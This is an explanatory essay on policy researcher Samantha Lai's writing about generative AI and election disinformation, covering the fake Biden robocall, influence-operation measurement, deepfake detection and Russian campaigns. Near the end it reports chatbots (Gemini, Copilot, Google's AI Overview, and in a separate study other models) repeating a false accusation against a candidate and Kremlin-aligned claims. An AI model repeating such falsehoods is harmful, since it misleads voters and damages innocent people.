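# Samantha Lai on generative AI and election disinformation

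## Lai's case that cheap technology makes old election threats worse

Samantha Lai is a policy researcher who wrote about elections, online platforms and disinformation at two Washington think tanks. At the first, the Brookings Institution, she studied platform governance, content moderation and the overlap of privacy and civil rights in the Center for Technology Innovation, according to *Samantha Lai*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists. By late October 2022 she had moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to Carnegie's staff page, *Samantha Lai*, she became a senior research analyst in the Information Environment Project and has since left.

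Her emphasis changed over those years. In 2022 she argued that cheap, widely available technology makes old forms of election deception worse. By January 2025 she and three co-authors were arguing that fears about generative AI had outrun any measurement of its effects. Her publications that bear on the subject, most of them joint work, are these:

- June 2022: *Data misuse and disinformation*, a Brookings commentary that she wrote alone. The Benton Institute (2022) listed it in its daily digest on 21 June.
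- 2022: *Examining the intersection of data privacy and civil rights*, also for Brookings, with Brooke Tanner.
- 24 October 2022: *Diasporas, Disinformation, Disenfranchisement*, with Jenny Tang, on election disinformation in languages other than English.
- May 2023: *Operational Reporting By Online Services*, with Naomi Shiffman and Alicia Wanless.
- 9 November 2023: *Emergency Management and Information Integrity*, with Iryna Adam, Arthur Nelson, Wanless and Kamya Yadav.
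- 21 November 2023: *Operational Reporting in Practice*, with Yadav, on the European Union's disinformation code.
- 22 March 2024: *What Does Information Integrity Mean for Democracies?*, with Yadav as first author, in the online journal Lawfare.
- 12 December 2024: *Understanding the Information Environment*, on research from the Majority World, Lai's term for the countries outside the wealthy Global North, where most people live.
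- 9 January 2025: *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, with Ben Nimmo, Derek Ruths and Wanless.
- 17 March 2025: *International Approaches to Research on the Information Environment*.

### The steps of an influence operation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is false content that people share without meaning to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a target audience, often by people who hide who they are. Generative AI refers to systems that learn from data to produce new text, images, audio or video. A deepfake is realistic audio, an image or video of a person that AI has made or altered. These terms don't always overlap. A politician can commission a deepfake of himself without deceiving anyone, and a typed message that deliberately gives the wrong polling date is disinformation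 even if no AI was used.

An operation aimed at voters has roughly four steps. People write or record the content, set up the accounts, websites or phone numbers that will appear to be its source, and distribute it through posts, paid advertisements, chat groups or calls. Voters then have to come across it and pay attention.

Generative AI makes the first step and much of the second cheaper. Investigators at the workshop behind the 2025 measurement paper told Lai and colleagues that operators had used it to create fake accounts, avatars and websites. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), earlier operations backed by Russia and others often relied on mass-duplicated content full of mistranslations and misused idioms, giveaways that a language model would largely remove.

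AI-generated content still has to reach an audience through social media, mass media, influencers or the telephone network. Lai and colleagues call the relation between the amount of content and the audience it reaches complex and nonlinear. The Brennan Center suggests that volume might help, because a flood of AI-made posts could manipulate the recommendation systems that decide what trends, but as of April 2024 its warning cited no actual case.

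### The 2022 argument

Lai's Brookings article, published less than five months before the American midterm elections of November 2022, begins by saying that social media give voters more information than anyone can sort, so they struggle to tell fact from fiction. Theenemies of fair elections she describes use old tactics. They give out wrong voting dates and polling places, warn of police or armed men at the polls, or play on Black and Latino voters' doubts about whether voting achieves anything.

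Lai next discussed the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Platforms design them to show people whatever they will most likely engage with, using data such as browsing histories, purchases and locations. Users who repeatedly see posts that fit their politics become more certain of what they already believe, and false stories spread among like-minded people. Lai linked this process to Stop the Steal, the movement that disputed Donald Trump's defeat in 2020, and to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Connecting agreeable posts to an insurrection is the largest inferential leap in the article, and she did not estimate how much the algorithms contributed to either the movement or the attack.

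Microtargeting uses personal data to send political messages, including false ones, to narrowly chosen groups. A false notice about a polling place can go to a single neighbourhood, where officials and reporters are less likely to notice it than if it went to the whole state. Platforms had begun to restrict the practice by 2022. In Marketplace's October interview *How political campaigns gather online data about voters* (2022), Lai said that Facebook had stopped advertisers from selecting people by race, religion or political affiliation. But she pointed out that an advertiser who can still select by ZIP code can use it as a stand-in for race. Campaigns can also gather location data through geofencing, which means marking out an area on a map and recording who enters or leaves it.

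Lai discusses automation and machine learning last, in one short paragraph. It covers bots (simple programs that operate fake accounts and repeat text people have written), software that generates realistic profile pictures for such accounts, and deepfake videos of politicians. The article contains nothing else on what people now call generative AI.

Lai granted that little of this was new, writing that many of the technologies are "simply modernized, digital methods" of doing what candidates have long done to gain an edge. Politicians have always changed their message to suit the audience, and the First Amendment lets them lie about their opponents. Efforts to keep minority voters from the polls are also far older than the internet, and she listed Jim Crow laws, felony disenfranchisement, purges of the voter rolls, gerrymandering and the unequal distribution of polling stations as examples.

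The evidence supports Lai's point that these threats predate tools such as voice cloning. The Brennan Center describes decades of flyers, and later robocalls, that gave false information about how and when to vote. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place the next day.

Lai gave two reasons why the same tactics do more harm now. The first is that the tools are "universally accessible at low or no cost", so anyone inside or outside the United States can use them against the groups that voting law protects. The second is that companies collect data on voters without any real limit. People seldom know what a platform has recorded about them, how it has profiled them, or how their feed differs from a neighbour's. Political actors can obtain data on voters' race, religion and party and tailor their messages to it. According to The Regulatory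 Review's *Mitigating Algorithmic Harms*, Lai and Tanner's piece on privacy and civil rights described access to personal data at an "unprecedented scale".

Cheap technology lets more people attempt a deception, and abundant data lets each of them choose a target more precisely. The data would have that effect even without generative AI.

Lai made the first claim in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers campaign technology in general, including social media accounts, bots, targeted advertisements and geofencing. Her example, Russian propaganda in 2016, did not involve generative AI. Some of these tools are also cheaper than others. A fake account costs almost nothing, but a campaign has to pay for microtargeted advertisements. Quoting the claim as a forecast about chatbots or voice cloning misreads it, although the later technology does fit the pattern.

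### What her examples support

The article opens with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over data collected from up to 87 million Facebook profiles without the users' consent. Lai wrote that the data was used to target advertisements for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. She also listed the Brexit referendum and elections in "over 200 countries", a figure that cannot be right because the United Nations has only 193 members. The case is good evidence that personal data can end up being used in politics on a huge scale, but the article doesn't address whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some reason to doubt that they did, pointing to the limited effectiveness of AI-driven microtargeting in political campaigns.

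Her second example, the Russian effort to suppress Black votes for Hillary Clinton in 2016, is better supported. The Brennan Center cites analyses by the Senate Intelligence Committee and Oxford's Computational Propaganda Research Project, which both found that Russia had made the attempt. Russian operatives stoked racial tension, urged Black voters to follow fake voting procedures and recommended a boycott of the election. In the same brief, the Brennan Center calls the evidence that foreign operations changed American election outcomes "limited". The example supports the cost argument less than it seems to, because a government backed the operation. It proves that foreigners could reach American voters over social media, but it is much weaker evidence of what a person without money or staff could do.

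The third example is CatholicVote, a political group that in 2020 used geofencing at a church to target the people who attended with pro-Trump messages. It collected their religious affiliation without telling them or asking their consent. This clearly illustrates Lai's second reason, the unlimited collection of data. It isn't an example of disinformation, because nothing in her account suggests that the messages were false. She was troubled by the method, which someone else could use to spread false claims.

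### Two AI cases from 2024

Lai returned to the subject with Yadav in March 2024, after generative AI had entered real campaigns. Their article opens with two examples, but most of it redefines the policy goal of information integrity.

One example came from Pakistan, where the former prime minister Imran Khan campaigned from prison with an AI-generated speech before the general election of February 2024 (their article calls it a presidential election). Any candidate who cannot speak in public could use the software the same way. The speech counts as a deepfake in the broad sense, but Khan himself used it to ask for votes in his own name. It is therefore an example of how AI changes campaigning, not of the kind of deception Lai had described in 2022.

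The other example was a series of phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state answered calls in which the fake voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". The advice was false, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcast services, describes in detail how the call came about. Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he regarded it as Biden's catchphrase. On the Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI tools. A little over an hour later he had two versions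 of the recording, made with software from the company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. According to the Brennan Center, the audio itself reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

That is about as cheap as the first step of an operation can get. The rest of the work was of an older sort:

- For a false source, Kramer searched federal campaign filings and took the phone number of a former state Democratic chair, who was the treasurer of a committee urging voters to write in Biden's name. People in New Hampshire, he explained later, are likelier to answer a local number.
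- For an audience, he supplied a list of people likely to vote in the Democratic primary.
- For distribution, he hired a commercial calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation, to place 9,581 calls in about an hour.

The $1 covered only the sound file, not the calls, the voter list or Kramer's knowledge of where to find a plausible number and whom to hire. Lai's claim about cost holds up well for the recording, since someone from outside politics made a passable imitation of the president's voice in a morning, but less well for the whole operation, which a professional ran with the ordinary tools of his trade. Her second reason also applies in a modest way, since an ordinary list of voters was enough to pick the targets.

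No one knows how many people stayed home because of the call. The FCC did not have to find out, because the law it applied requires intent to defraud or cause harm, but not proof that the fraud worked. But by about eight that evening, the former party chair, whose name the order withholds, had received eleven calls from unfamiliar numbers, and spent the rest of the night and the next day correcting the story. Reporters were covering it by Monday. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won on write-in votes.

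Yadav and Lai wrote, inaccurately, that "a private company" had used the imitation to discourage voting. Companies carried the calls, but Kramer commissioned them. He had said so publicly on 26 February, almost a month before the article appeared. He maintained that nobody else knew of the plan, including the campaign of Dean Phillips, a rival of Biden's he had done other work for.

They also wrote that the FCC had "outlawed" AI-generated robocalls in response. The commission's ruling of 8 February, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that an existing statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, applies to them. The act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and a cloned voice now counts as artificial. A legal alert published the next day, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*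 (2024), noted that headlines were announcing a ban, although the ruling left such calls legal under restrictions. A campaign may still place them to people who have given consent. The Brennan Center adds that political calls to landlines need no prior consent, and that Americans over 65 make up a disproportionate share of landline users.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act for using a false phone number, not for using AI. He would have been liable under the same act if he had hired a human impressionist. The commission verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was grave. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put some of the calls onto the network, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

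The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced Kramer's indictment on 23 May 2024 (*Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). A jury acquitted him on all counts on 13 June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had faced eleven counts of felony voter suppression and eleven of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Kramer admitted making the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about unregulated AI. His lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a straw poll that the voter suppression law didn't cover. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in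 that contest. These arguments concern one unusual primary and the wording of state law, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

Voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success in a federal civil suit. In a consent judgment posted by the League of Women Voters (2025), Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the call had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of the Voting Rights Act. Kramer never appeared in the case, and the court later entered a default judgment against him on all four claims. The court awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from running deceptive or intimidating robocall campaigns in any American election, the League announced. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

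## Why Lai and her co-authors say the effects have not been measured

Nobody knows how many people the fake Biden call kept from voting. In January 2025, Lai and three co-authors set out what researchers would need to answer such questions about elections and many other subjects. Her co-authors were Ben Nimmo, who investigates threats at OpenAI, Derek Ruths, a computer scientist at McGill University, and Alicia Wanless, who directs Carnegie's Information Environment Project.

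### Eighty-six publications and a workshop

Lai and her co-authors began by reviewing 86 journal articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Thirty came out in 2024. The fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making appeared in just over a third of the publications. Three other fears each appeared in a little more than a fifth: that influence operations would become easier to scale up, that people would use the tools for persuasion, and that trust in institutions would fall.

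Only nine of the 86 studies claimed to measure any impact. In these, researchers asked people whether they could tell AI-made content from human work, or how confident they were that they could, or tested whether seeing AI content affected their memory. All nine were one-off surveys or experiments in lab conditions, on a narrow range of topics and media.

An experiment in which someone mistakes a synthetic photograph for a real one doesn't show how the picture would affect an election. That person hasn't necessarily changed their mind about anything, and might never have seen the picture outside the lab. Lai and colleagues add that such experiments treat a single piece of content as the main cause of a belief, whereas people normally have earlier opinions, draw on several sources and see some claims repeatedly. Two further publications suggested ways to measure effects across a society, such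 as tracking trust over time or studying what happens after a sudden change of policy.

The authors then held a workshop with sixteen people, some of them investigators who track the abuse of AI and others researchers with experience of measuring change. They used the KJ Method, a group exercise in which people write down their ideas, sort them into categories and pick out the most important. The participants identified seven areas of concern: healthcare, the legal system, scams, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, information during natural disasters, elections, and intimate images made without consent. The authors number the areas, with elections sixth, but don't present the numbers as a ranking. Many of the seven involve crime, which the authors think may reflect what the participants investigate at work. A different group might well have drawn up a different list, so it is weak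 evidence about which harms are worst. The authors use it only as a set of test cases.

Participants paired off, took one case each and tried to design a way of measuring it. They kept running into the same four questions:

- How can researchers reliably tell that AI produced a piece of content?
- What is the baseline, meaning the measurement of how things stood before the change?
- Is the information ecosystem (a community of people, the technologies they communicate with and the content they produce and share) controlled or sprawling?
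- What else influences the outcome, and how can a study allow for it?

### Detecting what AI made

Six of the seven cases depended on the first question. In New Hampshire, Kramer admitted what he had done, but a researcher counting the fakes among a million posts can't rely on such admissions.

The simplest way to detect AI-generated content is to look or listen carefully, but people are bad at it. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. Only 2 of 24 estimates for text were clearly better than guessing, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices. Seven of the studies had fewer than ten judges, so their statistics may have missed some real skill. Warnings can help a lot, though voters seldom get them. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues that Ramos includes, participants who knew they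 might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, while those without the warning were right 52% of the time. Even with voices, people can do better than chance and still often be fooled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

Software classifiers look for traces that AI generation leaves in a file. They do well on laboratory collections and much worse on material in circulation. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on the images, audio and video in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of deepfakes from 2024, than on older tests. Poor tuning explains some of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one open method to 81% accuracy on the same collection by choosing better training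 settings, almost level with the best commercial product at 82%.

Detectors do even worse on political material, at least on video. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real incidents, mostly American. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly. On the videos, all three commercial tools did worse than a rule that calls everything fake, which scores well because most of the sample was fake. Several vendors advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the tools tested scored below 65%. The researchers tested the commercial tools in September 2025, and both detectors and generators have probably improved since then.

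Researchers can use an imperfect detector to estimate the total amount of AI content if they know how often it misses fakes and how often it flags genuine posts, because they can correct for those errors. But the error rates shift as new generators appear. And where AI content is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts in its output for a matching detector to find. Lai and colleagues warn that people can easily fake, remove or ignore watermarks. The European Union has since made marking a legal duty, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. According to the code, no single marking technique is enough in most cases, so images, audio and video should carry both a watermark and a digitally signed note in the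 file's metadata (the descriptive data that travels with a file). The code is voluntary, but the legal duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December, according to the European Commission. The Commission (2026) also reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The code's marking rules will help least against one of the oldest tricks on Lai's 2022 list, giving voters the wrong polling place. Such a message needs only a sentence, and ordinary text cannot carry metadata. The code also exempts very short text from watermarking. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no common benchmarks yet for judging whether the marks work, so companies will at first rely on their own tests.

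Provenance is a record of where content came from and how it was made. The Content Authenticity Initiative uses such records to authenticate media. A camera or app that supports its system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the recording, and a publisher can later check that the file still matches. A valid record is good evidence about that file, but plenty of genuine files have no record, so its absence proves very little. Lai and colleagues add that provenance rules would be hard to enforce on open-source models, and that treating a record as a sign of credibility could favour the biggest companies. Lin and colleagues also see a danger that users will trust a misleading picture because it carries no AI label.

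Some studies can avoid the problem. A court could ask the parties to declare whether they had used AI, and a hospital may already log its use. In elections, the easiest case to study is probably a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters wrong information, because a researcher can question it and compare its answers with the official list of polling places. This would show how often the chatbot is wrong, but not how many voters relied on it.

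### Baselines, and the step from output to audience

Researchers have no baseline for judging what generative AI has added to influence operations, because most of what they know about these operations comes from separate investigations and case studies that nobody has turned into a consistent series of figures. Online scams do have a usable baseline, since authorities were already recording victims' losses before generative AI arrived.

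Testing some fears requires two baselines. To find out whether fabricated academic articles are eroding knowledge, Lai and her colleagues would compare journals' rejection and retraction rates before and after AI, and separately track public opinion of scientific research. If fake papers multiplied but public trust did not change, the fear would be only partly right.

Lai and her co-authors only briefly mention that the relationship between output and audience is "complex and nonlinear", but this is the paper's most important point for Lai's 2022 argument about cheap tools. Ten times as many false posts would reach ten times as many voters only if audiences grew in step with output. People have limited time to read, platforms rank and remove posts, and a new account has no followers, so the extra posts might reach hardly anyone. Yet a single post can reach millions if a celebrity or a newspaper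 repeats it.

A nonlinear effect can still be large. An operation might gain almost nothing from more output until a few posts start to trend, and then gain a great deal. Lai and her co-authors reject an assumption behind the cost argument, but they offer no data on how the effect changes with output.

In the case of the New Hampshire call, for example, a hundred more recordings wouldn't have reached anyone else unless Kramer had also paid for more calls. Reaching voters is also not the same as convincing them, as Lai's Majority World interviews show. Later studies have examined output and persuasion separately.

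### Why "harm to democracy" is too broad

The third question separates courts and hospitals, which keep records and have fewer things to track, from whole societies. In a court, researchers could compare acquittal rates before and after generative AI among defendants who claimed that the evidence against them was fabricated.

The fourth question is about competing causes. After a hurricane, researchers can fairly easily count who evacuated. But to attribute a decision to stay to a false AI-generated post, they would have to account for people who stayed because they never received the evacuation order, didn't understand it, or couldn't afford to leave.

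Harm to democracy was the most common fear in the literature, and both questions are hard to answer for it. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, assesses each country on 25 factors, from free expression to the independence of the judiciary. AI might damage some factors and not others. Even a clear fall in the overall rating wouldn't identify the cause, because parties, candidates, the press and the economy would all have changed in the meantime.

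The effect of false voting information is a much narrower question. Voter suppression is illegal in the United States, so state authorities hold information on known incidents. Researchers can also survey voters about whether they planned to vote, where they looked for information and whether it sent them to the right place. They could then count the people who would have voted if they had received correct information. The method has weaknesses, since official records cover only the incidents that came to light and people tend to exaggerate their intention to vote to pollsters. Still, researchers could say in advance what result would count against the fear, which is hard to do for democracy as a whole.

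### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, researchers in one state survey a random sample of 10,000 people who intend to vote. At one election, 200 of them go to the wrong place or on the wrong day because of false information. At the next election, after AI tools have spread, the researchers survey a new sample of 10,000 and find 260.

The share has risen from 2% to 2.6%, an increase of 60 people. The margin of error on that difference is about 42 people either way, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain all of it, and something has probably changed. But before the researchers could attribute the increase to AI, they would have to address each of the four questions.

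**Detection.** They would need to know how many of the 260 acted on something AI had made. If they can trace 20 cases to AI but cannot tell who or what wrote the other messages, the true figure could be from 20 to 260.

One earlier election is a weak baseline. If the two elections before it had produced figures of 270 and 190, a change of 60 would not be unusual.

Voters get information from search engines, private chat groups and neighbours as well as from the election office, and no one can reconstruct everything that each of them saw. If the election office were their only source, the researchers could check every notice it sent.

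The rise from 200 to 260 misdirected voters may have other causes, such as moved polling stations or more first-time voters. A comparison with a similar state where no AI-made messages circulated would help to separate these causes. If the number there rose from 200 to 250, about 50 of the 60 extra cases in the first state would probably have occurred anyway, and the remaining 10 are too few to distinguish from chance. The comparison could also reveal a larger effect. If better official notices had cut the number in the comparison state from 200 to 150, and the first state had introduced the same notices, AI might account for 110 misdirected voters rather than 60.

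Even a good comparison does not show what the deceivers would have done without AI. If they would have written the same lie themselves and fooled the same people, AI saved them some work but did not change any additional votes.

### Baselines for whole countries

In February 2025 Wanless, Lai and John Hicks published a plan through the Carnegie Endowment for measuring entire national information ecosystems. Climate scientists can follow temperatures and water levels for decades, and the authors wanted equivalents that researchers could collect repeatedly, express in numbers and compare across cultures. The project examined 133 existing indices and consulted 33 researchers from 20 countries. The resulting framework has three groups and sixteen subcategories:

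| Group | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| People | Demographics; capacity (skills such as literacy) |
| Technologies | Device ownership; available services; use of those services; infrastructure; outages |
| Outputs | Advertising; content moderation; requests that platforms remove or restrict content; surveillance; media availability; media closures and mergers; news consumption; website consumption; trends in news topics |

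Most of these measures ignore what the content says, because judging it at scale is difficult and easily becomes political. This makes countries easier to compare, but it also means the finished baseline would not include the number of misdirected voters. In a study like the invented one, the baseline would help mainly with the fourth question, by recording what else had changed between the two elections, such as the closure of a local newspaper or a surge in political advertising.

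The authors describe the framework as a first step and haven't decided how much weight each factor should carry. Figures on population and broadband subscriptions were often available, but they found a major gap in data covering many years, because most existing studies were one-offs. For many of the factors, a country that starts collecting data now will have no baseline from before generative AI, though it will have one for later technologies.

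### Whether to measure first

The January paper contains no new data on the effects of AI. In the research it reviews, few people had tried to measure these effects, and those few had worked in lab conditions. This doesn't show that the effects were small, because researchers who cannot detect AI content and have no baseline will find nothing whether the harm is trivial or serious. Lai and her colleagues accept this, since they want measurements to learn whether the threats are "over-hyped or under-recognized".

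Some readers will wonder about the authors' interests. Nimmo worked at OpenAI, which stands to gain if regulators decide that the harms are unproven. He contributed in a personal capacity, and his job gave him a view of the abuse that few outside researchers have. Google and Meta helped fund the Information Environment Project, which ran the workshop and produced the February framework. The Carnegie Endowment says that donors cannot approve drafts or influence findings, and some of the proposals would probably displease them. The framework, for example, relies on regulation to make service providers report data about how people use their products.

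The paper gives practical reasons for measuring first. Without measurements, governments may neglect the problems that most need attention, or make changes that leave people worse off. But waiting also has drawbacks, because elections are held on fixed dates and a study comparing several of them could take a decade. A strict rule of measuring first, which Lai and her colleagues don't propose, would delay action longest on the sprawling systems that people worry about most, because those are the hardest to measure.

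How much evidence a policy needs depends largely on how much harm it would do if the fear behind it proved wrong. An election office can correct a false polling date the same evening without knowing how many people believed it, and the FCC fined Kramer without a count of lost votes. A law that restricted what people may publish, or required every camera maker to adopt provenance records, would burden many people who had deceived nobody, so the case for measuring the effects first is much stronger.

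## What evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows about cost, reach and persuasion

Lai and her co-authors argued in 2025 that nobody had measured AI's effects. Since January of that year, other researchers have measured some of these effects. Their studies also test Lai's 2022 argument that cheap tools make old deceptions worse. Two media researchers, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, go further than Lai and her co-authors and argue that the effects are small.

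### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite the articles. The date is fairly certain because they accidentally published some of the model's notes. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats negatively, as the instructions required.

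In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined the 22,889 articles the site posted from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its earlier, busier period. It had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the rise. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators no longer needed sources that already shared their slant, because they could use the model to add it to a story from Fox News.

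The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

DC Weekly's operators produced more with AI, without any visible loss of quality. They may also have spent less, but that is an inference, since Wack and colleagues don't know what the site cost to run. AI mainly gave the operators text that a search engine couldn't match to the original. It didn't replace a large staff of writers, because the operators had been copying and pasting articles, which was already about as cheap as publishing can be. Older operations did need writers. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election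 disinformation operations*, Russia had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week, but nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran it.

The study partly supplies the baseline that Lai's group had found missing three months earlier. The leaked notes largely solve the problem of detection, and the archive records the site's output before and after a known date. But the study covers only one site and doesn't compare it with a similar site that didn't use AI. Wack and colleagues accept that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. They also measured what the site published rather than how many people read it. The evidence on output favours Lai's 2022 position.

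### How far the invented stories travelled

Most of DC Weekly's articles were there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could lend credibility to more than a dozen stories that the operation had invented, largely about Ukrainian corruption. The best-known invention was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it.

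Microsoft later gave the name Storm-1516 to the campaign behind the yacht story. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the campaign is linked to Russian military intelligence and has been accused of interfering in American, German and Hungarian elections.

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, followed eleven of its stories from July 2023 to December 2024. Each claimed that Zelensky or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The stories were easy to trace because hardly anybody had previously mentioned Zelensky together with, for example, Cartier. For each story, the researchers counted X posts and Google searches that mentioned both the Zelenskys and the purchase, and compared the four weeks before its release with the five weeks from the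 release onwards. They also had a language model identify which posts in a sample of 40,000 about the couple alleged corruption of any kind.

The table gives the average rise over the earlier level, in percentage points of all posts or searches about the Zelenskys.

| Week | Posts on the invented story | Posts alleging corruption | Searches for the invented story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
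| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

Chance could explain all the figures for the last two weeks and for posts from two weeks on, so the effect was large but brief. Allegations of corruption rose from about 10% of posts to 17% in the week of release, then fell back. Only 11 of the 78 weeks contained a release, so the campaign added roughly one such post in every hundred over the whole period.

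Nearly every story received a fact-check, often quickly. Yet posts supporting the corruption claim outnumbered those debunking it by more than 27 to 1.

The stories spread mostly through paid influencers. Viginum, the French government unit that tracks foreign interference online, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bots to promote them. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which an American influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. That is a small payment, but it bought access to the influencer's existing audience, and generative AI doesn't provide an audience.

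This fits the warning from Lai and her co-authors that audiences don't grow in proportion to output. Eleven stories, released about seven weeks apart on average, accounted for a noticeable share of a worldwide conversation, while nobody has shown that thousands of rewritten articles attracted many readers by themselves. The study is also evidence against reading that warning to mean that influence operations reach hardly anybody.

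The study by Warren and colleagues is a limited test of AI because it didn't separate AI's contribution from that of the influencers, and the campaign's methods go back to the Cold War. The language model that sorted the posts tended to undercount, identifying only 58% of those that human coders had labelled as alleging corruption. The eleven stories make up only about 17% of the campaign's known output in the period, and the rest may have done worse.

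The researchers didn't measure beliefs or votes either. They think an operation can succeed without changing them, because politicians may mistake a noisy conversation for their supporters' opinion. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the Russians are "trying to change the conversation". The idea is plausible, and a few Republican politicians did repeat the stories. But the study contains no evidence that any of them changed a vote in Congress because of one.

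### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably generated by AI appeared on X. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. Researchers, including the social network analysis company Graphika, connected it to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. According to Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

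The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked AI tools whether Talarico faced such an accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. The AI Overview that Google places above its search results also repeated it, citing pages that didn't mention the accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, meaning a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. A chatbot that searches the web for a new accusation may find only the accusation itself, because reporters haven't had time to check it. Search engines have had this weakness for years, but they show a list of sources, whereas a chatbot gives an answer.

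*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a 2026 brief from the Global Disinformation Index, suggests that the problem goes beyond one video. The Index's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers counted for each. Because the researchers chose the topics for their lack of coverage, the figure doesn't indicate how chatbots answer ordinary questions about politics.

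In Lai's 2022 account, and mostly in the 2025 paper, AI helps make the content and something else has to deliver it. In the Talarico case, AI products did some of the delivering, though the operators didn't pay for it and may not have intended it. This strengthens the 2022 argument, because it gives operators without money or followers a free channel that seems authoritative. NewsGuard showed that the tools gave the false answer, but not how many voters asked the question, so how much this added in Texas is unknown.

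### What the persuasion experiments found

Simon and Altay, who doubt the power of microtargeting, argue in their July 2025 Knight Institute paper *Don't Panic Yet* that people have overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. Mass persuasion is hard for anyone, because voters have long-standing loyalties and many other influences on them. The content also has to reach the right people. Earlier research on foreign operations is consistent with this. The studies that Warren and colleagues review found no change in the attitudes or votes of people exposed to Russian accounts, although such studies miss anyone who heard a story second-hand.

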